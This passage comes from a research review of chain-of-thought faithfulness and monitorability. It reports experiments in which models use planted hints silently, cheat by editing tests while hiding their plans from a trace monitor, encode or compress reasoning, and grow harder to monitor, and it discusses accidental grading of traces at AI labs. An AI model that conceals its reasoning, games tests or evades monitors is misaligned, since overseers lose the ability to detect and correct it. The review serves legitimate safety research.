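Their own reward compares the probability of the answer after the original trace with its probability after the same lines in random order. Training with this reward gave 46.8% accuracy, but with only 500 test problems, the three-point lead over SR could be due to chance. The model also acknowledged planted hints in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative, which suggests that rewarding causal dependence may also improve completeness. A frozen copy of the original model computes the reward,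 so a high reward doesn't prove that the trained model uses its trace.

### Training on cues

The training experiments by Chen and colleagues measured completeness directly. The researchers expected that outcome rewards on difficult maths and coding problems would teach Claude to rely more on its trace, and so to mention hints more often. According to Anthropic, the rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, relative to where it started, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training. The 63% relative gain on MMLU was therefore a rise from about 17% to 28%.

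In the other experiment, each prompt contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by giving that answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In some traces the model argued at length for the wrong answer, while in others it supported the right one and then abruptly switched.

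A model that copies the hint earns the reward whatever its trace contains, so this training neither rewarded nor penalized mentioning the hint. The invented arguments probably come from earlier training, in which the model learned to support its answers with subject-matter reasons. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a reward without disclosing that it does so, even when nothing penalizes disclosure.

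### Models that judge images

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers improve because of the trace or independently of it. They studied Qwen2.5-VL models that look at a photograph, write a trace and rate the photograph's technical quality. Training rewarded ratings close to human ratings. To find out what the ratings depended on, the researchers replaced each trace with one written for another image, or with meaningless filler of the same length. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings of the image in the prompt.

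| Model | Own trace | Trace for another image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, a trace about the wrong image misled both models almost completely. After training, the smaller model relied mainly on the image, but the trace still strongly influenced the larger one. The filler results show that neither model needed a trace to rate an image, even before training, so the swapped traces measure how far a trace can mislead a model rather than how much the model needs one.

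The traces did become more informative. When the original 7B model used traces from the trained one, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Training had improved both the traces and the ability to rate images directly, and the smaller model became good enough at rating directly that the trace was almost redundant. The formula for the average reward allows both kinds of improvement.

Li and colleagues also added a "preliminary rating" of 4.50 or 1.50 to each prompt. In one training run, the high number accompanied the better images about 90% of the time. The resulting model reached a correlation of 0.88 when this cue was right, but −0.01 when the researchers reversed it. In a control run, the numbers were random. Switching the cue from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the model's rating of the same image by an average of 0.82 points before the control run and 0.007 points after it. Outcome rewards can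 thus teach a model to follow a cue or to ignore it, depending on whether the cue predicts the reward.

A trained model may also contradict its own trace. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, fine-tuned models on questions about images and found that accuracy rose while the answers matched the traces' conclusions less often. They call this agreement faithfulness, but acknowledge that it doesn't test what caused the answer. A careful reader could spot such a contradiction, but not a hint that the trace omits.

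The same researchers suppressed the reasoning traces of five published models, all trained from the same 7B model with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on five sets of visual questions changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points. Such questions need little written reasoning, so they are a poor guide to what outcome rewards do on long calculations.

### Evidence for a stronger link

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about outcome rewards. The researchers replaced a model's trace with random content and measured the relative drop in accuracy:

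(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They also added a biasing instruction to the prompt and measured its effect the same way. A task counts as "ideal" if the trace has a statistically significant effect on accuracy and the instruction doesn't. After GRPO training on maths problems, four of six tasks were ideal for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, up from one.

This improvement came about because the instruction's effect was no longer significant on three tasks, though on one of these it had fallen only from 3.1% to 1.9%. The average effect of the trace fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, so stronger dependence on the trace doesn't explain the improvement. Resistance to irrelevant instructions is valuable, but it is a different property from causal dependence on the trace.

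The paper's results for the pretrained version of the same model are better evidence for its claim. Averaged over the six tasks, the effect of the trace rose from 41% to 68% in the first 600 training steps and was still 65% after 2,000. Most of the increase came from arithmetic. On addition problems, the effect rose from 5% to 98%. Before training, the pretrained model made little use of its traces for addition and had much to gain from them, whereas the instruction-tuned model already depended on its traces.

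Gains in monitorability also tend to come early. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on several kinds of problem. They planted hints and had another model judge from the traces whether the reasoning models had used them. Their score multiplies the share of hint-driven answers that the judge correctly identifies by the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.11 with maths problems and by 0.15 with a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following. Over the next 500 steps, it fell by 0.04 with maths and rose by another 0.09 with the mixture. The early figures use the best result within the first 300 steps, so they probably include some luck.

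Xiong and colleagues attribute these gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger reliance on the trace. Scores were lower when the answer put more attention on the trace, as measured by the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge, however, that attention is weak evidence about causes. When they instead edited the conclusion of a trace, the version of Qwen3-4B that followed the edit more often usually had the higher score. Their results therefore don't establish whether the answer's causal dependence on the trace increased along with monitorability.

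### The task and the model's history

A synthetic generator produces the ReasoningGym problems, but a pretrained model writes the traces, using habits and knowledge from its earlier training. Separating the influence of the problems from that of the earlier training requires holding one of them fixed.

The task matters even when the model stays the same. Yu and colleagues used one 3-billion-parameter model and the same kind of reward throughout, yet CIR rose on some tasks and fell on others. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the task, because pretraining had prepared the model better for some tasks than for others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) has the same problem. Jia and Mu altered steps in traces written by Gemma models and attributed 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty. But they measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, which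 depends on the model as well as the task.

Difficulty can also affect the two parts of faithfulness in opposite ways. In Jia and Mu's experiments, answers depended more on the trace when the task was harder. Xiong and colleagues found that more difficult test questions made hint use harder to detect, and Anthropic reports that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. Written reasoning and hints are both more useful to a model when a problem is hard.

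The fine-tuning experiment isolates the effect of the model's earlier training much better. The eight tasks, the reward and the network stayed the same, and fine-tuning on 64 example traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4. So neither the puzzles nor the reward made the low scores unavoidable. Without the examples, the model started with no useful way of writing out the solution, and rewarding right answers did not lead it to one.

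More training with the same reward may not help either. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model four times as long improved it only slightly and did not really change its strategy. But reinforcement learning can sometimes bring out steps that a model hardly ever wrote before. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied small models whose pretraining the researchers controlled, and found that on harder puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had been missing but also reinforced wrong ones.

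The maze models had no pretraining on language, but the effect of outcome rewards on their traces also depended on the traces they had first learned from.

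## Training that rewards or penalizes what the trace says

Outcome reinforcement learning pays the same for every trace that ends in a right answer. Some training also scores the text of the trace, so a model can gain or lose reward through its choice of words. The reward for one response then has two parts:

total reward = output reward (final answer and actions) + trace reward (text of the trace)

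Developers may deliberately reward or penalize what the trace says, for example to discourage a model from planning to cheat. They may also do so by accident, if the program that grades the answers also receives the traces. In both cases, the model can get a higher reward by changing what it does or by changing only what it writes.

### Penalizing plans to cheat

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model at OpenAI for writing about cheating in its reasoning trace (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The model worked on small software projects and earned its reward by making a set of tests pass. It was able to edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers could detect this kind of cheating without reading the trace, by restoring the original tests and checking whether the model's solution still passed.

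With no penalty, the model cheated increasingly often as training went on, and it wrote about this openly. A monitor that read only the traces eventually flagged almost every case. The researchers then repeated the training, but this time the model also had to avoid being flagged. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

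A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and cheating always works.

| Behaviour | Average reward for passing the tests | Average reward for passing the tests without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating, with the plan in the trace | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, with no plan in the trace | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice, so at first the model gains by attempting the task honestly more often. But cheating silently still earns the most reward, and once the model does it occasionally, training reinforces it. The experiment followed a similar course. Early in training, the penalized model was more capable than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often, and it began concealing its cheating later.

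Baker and colleagues also used the monitor only to filter finished responses, letting each model try a problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a response. Midway through training, the unpenalized model often produced no response that the monitor accepted. Such failures are inconvenient, but the developer can tell from them that something is wrong. The penalized model always produced a response that the monitor accepted, but from about a quarter of the way into training, a growing share of these accepted responses were cheats.

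The cheating in this experiment was simple enough to do without written planning, and the monitor could not see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to conceal because, under the necessity claim, the model would have to plan it in writing. During the training of a more advanced model, a monitor that saw both traces and actions caught 95% of cases of two widespread kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions caught 60%. To keep this advantage, the researchers suggest that developers not reward or penalize what the trace says and accept a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker or more expensive models.

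### When the two rewards conflict

In other experiments, traces stayed readable even though training rewarded or penalized them. Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed an explanation in 2026. They argue that the output reward shapes the computation a model carries out, including the part it does in writing, while the trace reward shapes only the words. In their view, whether a trace stays readable depends on whether the words that earn the trace reward can still describe the computation that earns the output reward. They distinguish three cases.

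- The rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do computations that also improve its output. Rewarding correct reasoning steps is the usual example.
- They are orthogonal if some trace can both score well and describe the computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can still write out its plan to cheat in capitals.
- They are in conflict if no high-scoring trace can describe the computation needed for a high output reward. The penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment is in conflict with the reward for passing the tests, as long as cheating is the way to pass them.

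The framework predicts that only conflicting rewards will damage monitorability. Aligned rewards should improve it, and orthogonal ones should make no difference.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks. In the first, a model tracks a sequence of coin flips and reports the coin's final state, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the second, the model inserts a hidden flaw, or backdoor, into code, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers combined each task with several trace rewards, classified each combination in advance, and then optimized the models for it, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a variant that works through the prompt. Monitorability fell sharply with the conflicting rewards and stayed high with the others.

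The conflicting rewards were also considerably harder to optimize. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason transparently, which training has to overcome. Research on how well models can control their traces on request is consistent with this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which models were told how to word their traces, for example to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models followed such instructions less than 10% of the time, although they followed similar instructions about their final output 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 noted that it had used a forbidden word in its trace, then used it four more times.

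But training can still change the traces of a model that can't follow such an instruction. Baker and colleagues' model was never told to conceal anything, and thousands of small updates still removed the evidence from its traces. The difficulty of optimizing conflicting rewards therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. This delay could also explain why earlier studies disagreed, since some may have stopped before the pressure took effect. However, it makes the framework harder to refute, because whenever a conflicting reward does no damage, the framework's defenders can say that the training was too short.

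To apply the framework, a developer also has to know which behaviour earns the output reward. If the tests in a coding task are sound, a penalty for writing about cheating doesn't conflict with that reward, because the model passes by solving the problem and can describe how it did so. If the tests have a loophole, the penalty does conflict with the reward. Developers often don't know about the loophole, which is why they want a monitor. So the classification is most reliable in designed experiments, where the researchers know what the model must do to succeed.

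The framework also assumes that traces are transparent before the pressure starts. Kaufmann and colleagues limit it to computation the model carries out in the trace and don't claim that traces are otherwise faithful. The framework explains little about cases where models leave planted cues out of their traces even without a penalty for mentioning them.

### A toy task in a pretrained model

Like the arithmetic and maze tasks, the coin-flip task is artificial, and the experimenter knows which intermediate results belong in the trace. For example, if a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over, leaves it alone, and turns it over again, a readable trace might be "heads, tails, tails, heads".

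Unlike the maze transformers, the model in the coin-flip experiment had already learned what "heads" and "tails" mean. The experiment can therefore test, on a simple task, how much reward pressure a model can be put under before its reasoning stops being readable. A transformer trained from scratch can't be used to test this because it doesn't reason readably to begin with. The experiment also compares different trace rewards on the same task with the same output reward, so task difficulty can't explain why only some of them harmed monitorability.

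The conflicting reward in the coin-flip task was a penalty on length. To avoid the penalty, the model shortened its notation until a reader could no longer be certain what it referred to. The answer may still have depended on every character. If so, the trace would pass a test that edits it to see whether the answer changes, even though nobody else could read it.

Baker and colleagues distinguish illegible traces from unfaithful ones. They call a trace faithful with respect to some behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that behaviour, and legible if the monitor can use that information. A French trace can be faithful but illegible to a monitor that reads only English. The distinction matters because a better monitor might decipher a compressed trace, but no monitor can recover a plan that the model never wrote down. The two failures are hard to tell apart from the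 outside. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the trace was faithful but illegible to the first, but if every monitor fails, the trace may be unfaithful or merely illegible to all of them.

A length penalty doesn't always conflict with the output reward. Reasoning models often repeat themselves and recheck results, and a mild penalty could remove the repetition while leaving the necessary steps readable. The conflict begins when the penalty is strict enough to affect those steps. The coin-flip task shows that this can happen, but how strict the penalty must be in a larger model will depend on how much that model can work out without writing it down.

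### Grading traces by accident

Most developers say they try not to reward or penalize traces, but OpenAI and Anthropic have found that some of their graders had access to them. A grader is typically a language model that scores a record of the trained model's work. If that record includes the trace, the score may depend on what the trace says.

Anthropic mistakenly exposed reasoning traces to the reward more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed them in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's traces, apparently because it had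 not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood Research estimates that looking at 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance that 100 random episodes include none of the affected ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier error. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that would work better for rare errors. It would change only the trace and check whether the score changes.

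In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect trace grading and found cases in its own past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

OpenAI found no clear sign of damage from accidentally grading reasoning traces during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence. Giving the grader access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores. OpenAI also measured the models' monitorability, using tests it had introduced a few months earlier in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It retrained GPT-5.4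 Instant without the error and got the same score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders that can't see the trace may disagree in 3% of cases because their prompts differ slightly, so a 1% effect of seeing the trace would go unnoticed. The monitorability score would hardly change if a model lost only one rare habit, such as occasionally writing that it wants more power.

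The review supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned such goals in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and lost reward only in those. That would be 15 episodes in a million (1.5% × 0.1%), though the review multiplies incorrectly and gives 150. Even 15 in a million might be a lot, because the training was so large. If it involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the affected episodes would contain about 150 million tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments in which traces withstood such pressure, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But these experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the trace sounds.

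The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the error suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions that require written planning. The main loss would be evidence that the model was misaligned at all. This damage would be narrower than the collapse that Kaufmann and colleagues measured. A coin-flip task can't detect it because the monitor in that task looks for something that belongs in every trace.

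### Pressure that no grader applies

A model can learn to change its traces even when no grader sees them. Baker and colleagues list several indirect pressures. Users may prefer a response partly because of a summary of its trace. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor finds, the model may keep exploiting the ones it doesn't write about, although the researchers had seen no evidence of this. And because the same network produces the trace and the final response, training the response to look acceptable can also change the trace.

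Redwood Research finds it plausible that this last effect, known as spillover, matters about as much as accidental grading. In the article on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models and that training is largely responsible, though he doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause. He thinks Claude doesn't clearly separate its trace from its response and sometimes reasons in the response, where ordinary training penalizes anything that looks bad. Later models can also inherit the result if developers train them on text from earlier ones.

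Spillover would also help explain why Olmo 3 became less open about planted answers after preference tuning in Dhoot's study. But both explanations are conjectures. To test them, an experiment would have to vary the pressure on the response without showing graders the trace.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's documentation, which calls this a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI stresses that the most worrying findings come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the decline continued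 with Astra's successor in some of OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may misbehave less, but Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that flags can also disappear because traces contain less to flag. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, objects to OpenAI's alignment evidence on these grounds. OpenAI monitors actions as well as traces, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

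The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in the commentary, believes it comes from a jump in intelligence, not from direct pressure on the trace or changes in architecture. He reports that control over the trace increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. He also reports that, across several generations of models, such control is correlated with the ability to solve problems without a trace.

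Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried from the beginning not to supervise the reasoning process. He gives three reasons why its traces are nevertheless becoming less reliable for monitoring: models can do more without written reasoning, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes the boundary between the trace and supervised text less clear. This third reason is a form of spillover, so Korbak can be right that nobody trained directly against the trace, even if training still put pressure on it.

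Architecture is the most contested point. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the claim that Astra is a looped transformer, which can do more computation before each token. The experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Pachocki responded that the longest chain of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out long hidden deliberation before each token, but a comparison with Sol would be more useful, because OpenAI measured the decline against Sol. Inc. Russia reports that a study by OpenAI researchers attributes the decline to architecture, training methods and cost-cutting as well as greater ability. If this second-hand account is accurate, the study contradicts Korbak.

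The commentary also gives reason to doubt that ability fully explains the drop, which was larger than the earlier trend suggested. It adds that reinforcement learning increased control over the trace in Astra, whereas OpenAI's previous research had found that it reduces control. One model's departure from a short trend is weak evidence for any particular cause, but the reversal does suggest that something about the training changed.

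According to the commentary, the decline is concentrated in tests where a model might have reason to keep its reasoning from being read. Training pressure on wording could produce this pattern, but so could greater ability, if those tests also need less written reasoning. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by comparing steps that a grader would dislike with steps that nobody would object to, where both are equally easy to do without writing. Astra should omit both kinds equally often if it simply needs to write less, but should omit the objectionable steps more often if training has put pressure on its wording.

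## Synthetic setups that include the missing pressures

Outside researchers can't repeat GPT-6 Astra's training with one pressure removed to see whether its traces become easier to monitor. But they can train a known flaw into a smaller language model, called a model organism, and study that. A model organism has already learned ordinary language, unlike a small transformer trained from scratch, and researchers know which flaw they added, which isn't possible with a deployed model. *SIFT* (2026) mentions forcing unfaithfulness by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out.

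### Three flaws in copies of one model

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think on three puzzles from ReasoningGym. The tasks are to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, solve problems involving dates and business days, and find the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. The researchers chose these puzzles because a different model, Qwen3-4B, solved only 15% to 18% of them without a reasoning trace but more than 90% with one. They used 5,000 training examples for each puzzle and each flaw.

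- Post-hoc rationalization: the prompt gives the correct answer and asks for "plausible reasoning" that leads to it. The model learns to produce an ordinary correct trace.
- Encoded reasoning: a fixed codebook replaces numbers and key words in the trace. In the calendar puzzle, 1 becomes "sun" and Monday becomes "sol-day".
- Internalized reasoning: the trace discusses a different puzzle, but the answer is right for the one in the prompt. This resembles the swapped maze traces, except that the model has been pretrained.

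A reader can confirm the last two flaws from the output. In the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the model writes in code or about the wrong puzzle and still answers correctly. They found it difficult to train a model to show these two flaws without losing accuracy. They also removed, reworded or replaced the traces, and the effects on the answer mostly matched what they expected for each flaw.

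The post-hoc flaw is harder to confirm. In one example, the model sees the string 10001111001110 and the answer −1, which means that no number of swaps can make the string alternate. This is because it has eight 1s and six 0s, and a good trace will point this out whether or not the model was given the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasoning must be post hoc because the answer was already in the prompt, but a model can see an answer and still work out its own. When they removed the trace, the prompt still contained the answer, so the model could copy it. A better check would supply a wrong answer, which a model that rationalizes would defend and one that solves the puzzle would contradict.

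Researchers can also induce rationalization without putting the answer in the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* describes a direction in the activations that represents whether the model considers an option correct. Steering along this direction made models invent a trace to support the chosen option. The researchers found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, as the necessity claim predicts.

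### Models that use hints silently

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, so the hints turned wrong answers into right ones on at least 60% of the questions. The model never mentioned the hints and made up plausible reasoning instead.

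They then looked for the flaw inside the network, using tools that other researchers had trained to reconstruct the original model's activations. Where these tools fail on the new model, training has probably added new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23 and were very similar for correct and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.971). Singhal and Kumar conclude that the model has a concealment mechanism that works regardless of the hint's content. But they also report that the hint-specific part of the change was about ten times smaller than the total change from training. A general change in how the model formats its responses could also produce the high correlation, because it would appear with both kinds of hint.

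This model was meant to be silent, so it is weak evidence about whether silence develops when nobody aims for it. An experiment by Jia and colleagues is better evidence. They gave Gemma 3 1B generated arithmetic problems with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The guess was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

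A model that always copied the professor would score 75%, and accuracy levelled off at about that figure. During training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but the share of traces that contained the guessed number stayed low and unstable. This share can overstate how often traces mention the guess, because it includes traces that calculate their way to the same number. The low rate suggests that many traces didn't contain the answer, let alone the reason for it. When the researchers changed the number in the prompt or in the trace, the answer increasingly followed the prompt. So this model's traces had become less complete, and its answers depended on them less.

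Jia and colleagues repeated the training with the same reward but let only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the updates. The new model included the guessed number in its traces much more often and did better on problems with a wrong guess. How the updates spread credit over a response can therefore matter as much as which behavior is rewarded.

### Installed flaws and natural ones

A flaw that researchers install may differ from one that develops by itself, even if the traces look alike. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared artificial cases with traces that human annotators had labelled unfaithful. They made some of the artificial cases by instructing models to start from an answer and justify it. In the others, a hint changed the model's answer but did not appear in the trace. For each kind of artificial case, they trained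 a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish the artificial traces from genuine ones, then tested it on the human-labelled traces.

Probes trained on the instructed cases did not work on the labelled traces. Probes trained on the hint cases did, but only for some models and question sources, and only where the answer was wrong. The human labels aren't ground truth, since annotators can't see what caused an answer. Still, the comparison gives reason for caution about designs like the post-hoc model of Liu and colleagues, which is also given the answer and asked to justify it. It supports inducing flaws with a hint, without telling the model how to respond to it.

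The training that gives a model a flaw can also leave detectable signs of its own. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with flaws such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They compared each organism's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web pages, and the differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An automated investigator given these differences identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. None of these organisms was built to have unfaithful reasoning traces, but many of the organisms built for that purpose come from similarly narrow training. A method that finds the flaw in such a model may only be detecting signs of the narrow training, so it might not find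 the same flaw in a model that acquired it during broad training.

Even the explanations of a model organism may be artificial. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, for example about buying a car. A third were also trained to explain the true rule, a third to cite details that played no part in it, and a third were not trained to give explanations. Zhong and colleagues accept some loss of realism in exchange for knowing the true rule exactly. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it can't have caused it, so these models are useful for studying false explanations but not for testing whether an answer depends on a trace.

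In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the *Pando* models that had received no training in explanation. A judge tried to distinguish their traces on school maths problems from those of the original model. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable, the published models scored 46.7%. Scores improved significantly when they retrained the models by preference tuning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

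Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the marks in the activations. But when Wang, Bau and Wallace mixed in ordinary chat data, the traces became less natural in all six of their comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the traces used bullet points, versus 1.5% for the original model. A fix for unnatural activations can therefore make the traces unnatural, and unnatural traces are the bigger problem for research on faithfulness.

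They also installed biases in medical models by training them on examples that contained only answers. One model learned to prefer a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and another to prefer low doses for Asian patients. Any reasoning the models wrote during testing therefore came from their earlier training. The researchers chose the cause of the answer but not how the model would explain it, which is closer to how a deployed model might acquire a bias. An automated auditor that could only prompt the models was more successful when their traces mentioned the bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79).

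Reinforcement learning can also lead models to rationalize without being asked to. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models learned from rewards that did not depend on the trace. During training on five tasks, they went from genuinely weighing written principles in their traces to justifying what the reward favoured, such as complying with a user's request. The change was smoothest in runs where the prompt told the model to say what it wanted to do before considering the principles. That order encourages rationalization, but it stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain the change.

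### A cue in the arithmetic task

Researchers can't control everything these pretrained models have learned. They can in the arithmetic task of Wang and colleagues, which could be extended to include the missing pressures. The design below is only an illustration with no experimental results, and its figures follow from the rules of the task.

In the original task, the question 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19 and the answer 96, because the arithmetic is modulo 97. Suppose the generator adds a cue that names an answer, such as 21. Most demonstrators, the imaginary authors of the training traces, ignore the cue and write 18 − 19 → 96. Others take 21 as their answer and work backwards. They need a number that gives 21 when 19 is subtracted, so they write

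2 × 9 − 19, cue 21 → 40 − 19 → 21

and leave the cue out of the step. In general, for a cue *k* and a question that ends in − *c*, the backward-written step starts with

*d*′ = *k* + *c* (modulo 97)

This setup combines a misleading cue with explanations written to fit a known answer. Unlike a randomly damaged step, a step written backward from the answer always agrees with it. Subtracting *c* from the number written in the step therefore gives the answer in every training example, whether the demonstrator worked forward or backward. Neither the question nor the cue predicts the answer as reliably, so next-token training should teach the model to compute its answer from the step.

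Such a model would pass the test of causal dependence, because it would answer 31 if an experimenter changed the 40 to 50. But its trace would not show why it wrote 40. Only changing the cue would reveal that, because with a cue of 30 the model would write 49 − 19 → 30. The table compares this model with three others.

| How the model works | Question 2 × 9 − 19, cue 21 | Answer after changing the written step to 50 − 19 | Output after changing the cue to 30 |
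|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, using the step | 18 − 19 → 96 | 31 | 18 − 19 → 96 |
| From the question, ignoring the step | 18 − 19 → 96 | 96 | 18 − 19 → 96 |
| Backwards from the cue | 40 − 19 → 21 | 31 | 49 − 19 → 30 |
| Copying the cue into the answer | 18 − 19 → 21 | 21 | 18 − 19 → 30 |

Editing the step can't distinguish the honest model in the first row from the one that works backwards, since both answer 31. Changing the cue does distinguish them, but if the experimenter looks only at the answers, it can't distinguish working backwards from copying. It takes both tests to identify all four models.

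Real language models show similar behavior. The model in the trigonometry example from Barez and colleagues behaved much like the backward demonstrator. Cues also act through traces without appearing in them in the transplanted-trace experiment from *Thought Branches* (2025) and in the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured. The Gemma model that Jia and colleagues trained seems closer to the last row of the table.

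The experimenter would need to choose the share of backward-written examples carefully. When the cue is right, working backwards gives the same text as working forwards. For a cue of 96, the step starts with 96 + 19 = 115, which is 18 modulo 97. If the cue is right 75% of the time and 20% of demonstrators work backwards, the backward work is visible in only 5% of examples (0.25 × 0.2). On questions with a wrong cue, the best prediction is then 80% for the forward step and 20% for the backward one. The experimenter would never see the flaw by always taking the most probable output, but would see it about a fifth of the time by sampling.

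The toy also makes the flaw unrealistically easy to detect. Anyone who multiplies 2 by 9 can see that 40 is wrong. Even if honest demonstrators sometimes made mistakes that carried through to the answer, readers could still identify the backward traces because their mistakes lead to the cued number. Suppose 10% of forward traces contain such a mistake. On questions with a wrong cue, a forward mistake leads to exactly the cued number in about 0.08% of cases (0.8 × 0.1 × 1/96), compared with 20% for working backwards, so the odds that such a trace is backward are about 240 to 1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random mistake lands on the cued option a third of the time, and the odds fall to 7.5 to 1. Replacing the multiplication with a fact that the reader can't look up, such as a person's height in the made-up database, would keep the reader from seeing the mistake itself.

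### Adding the rewards

After this training, the experimenter could add a stage of outcome reinforcement learning. If the cue is right 75% of the time, following it earns an average reward of 0.75. A model that calculates correctly more often than that does better by ignoring the cue. The small transformers reached about 99% on the original task, so the questions would have to be harder for following the cue to earn more. Even then, the model would earn the same reward whether it worked backwards from the cue or copied it into its answer. The reward would influence whether the model used the cue, but the wording of the trace would depend mostly on what the model had learned from the demonstrators.

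Rewarding or penalizing the wording requires a trace that can mention the cue. Some demonstrators could write a symbol, say C, whenever they used it:

2 × 9 − 19, cue 21 → C, 40 − 19 → 21

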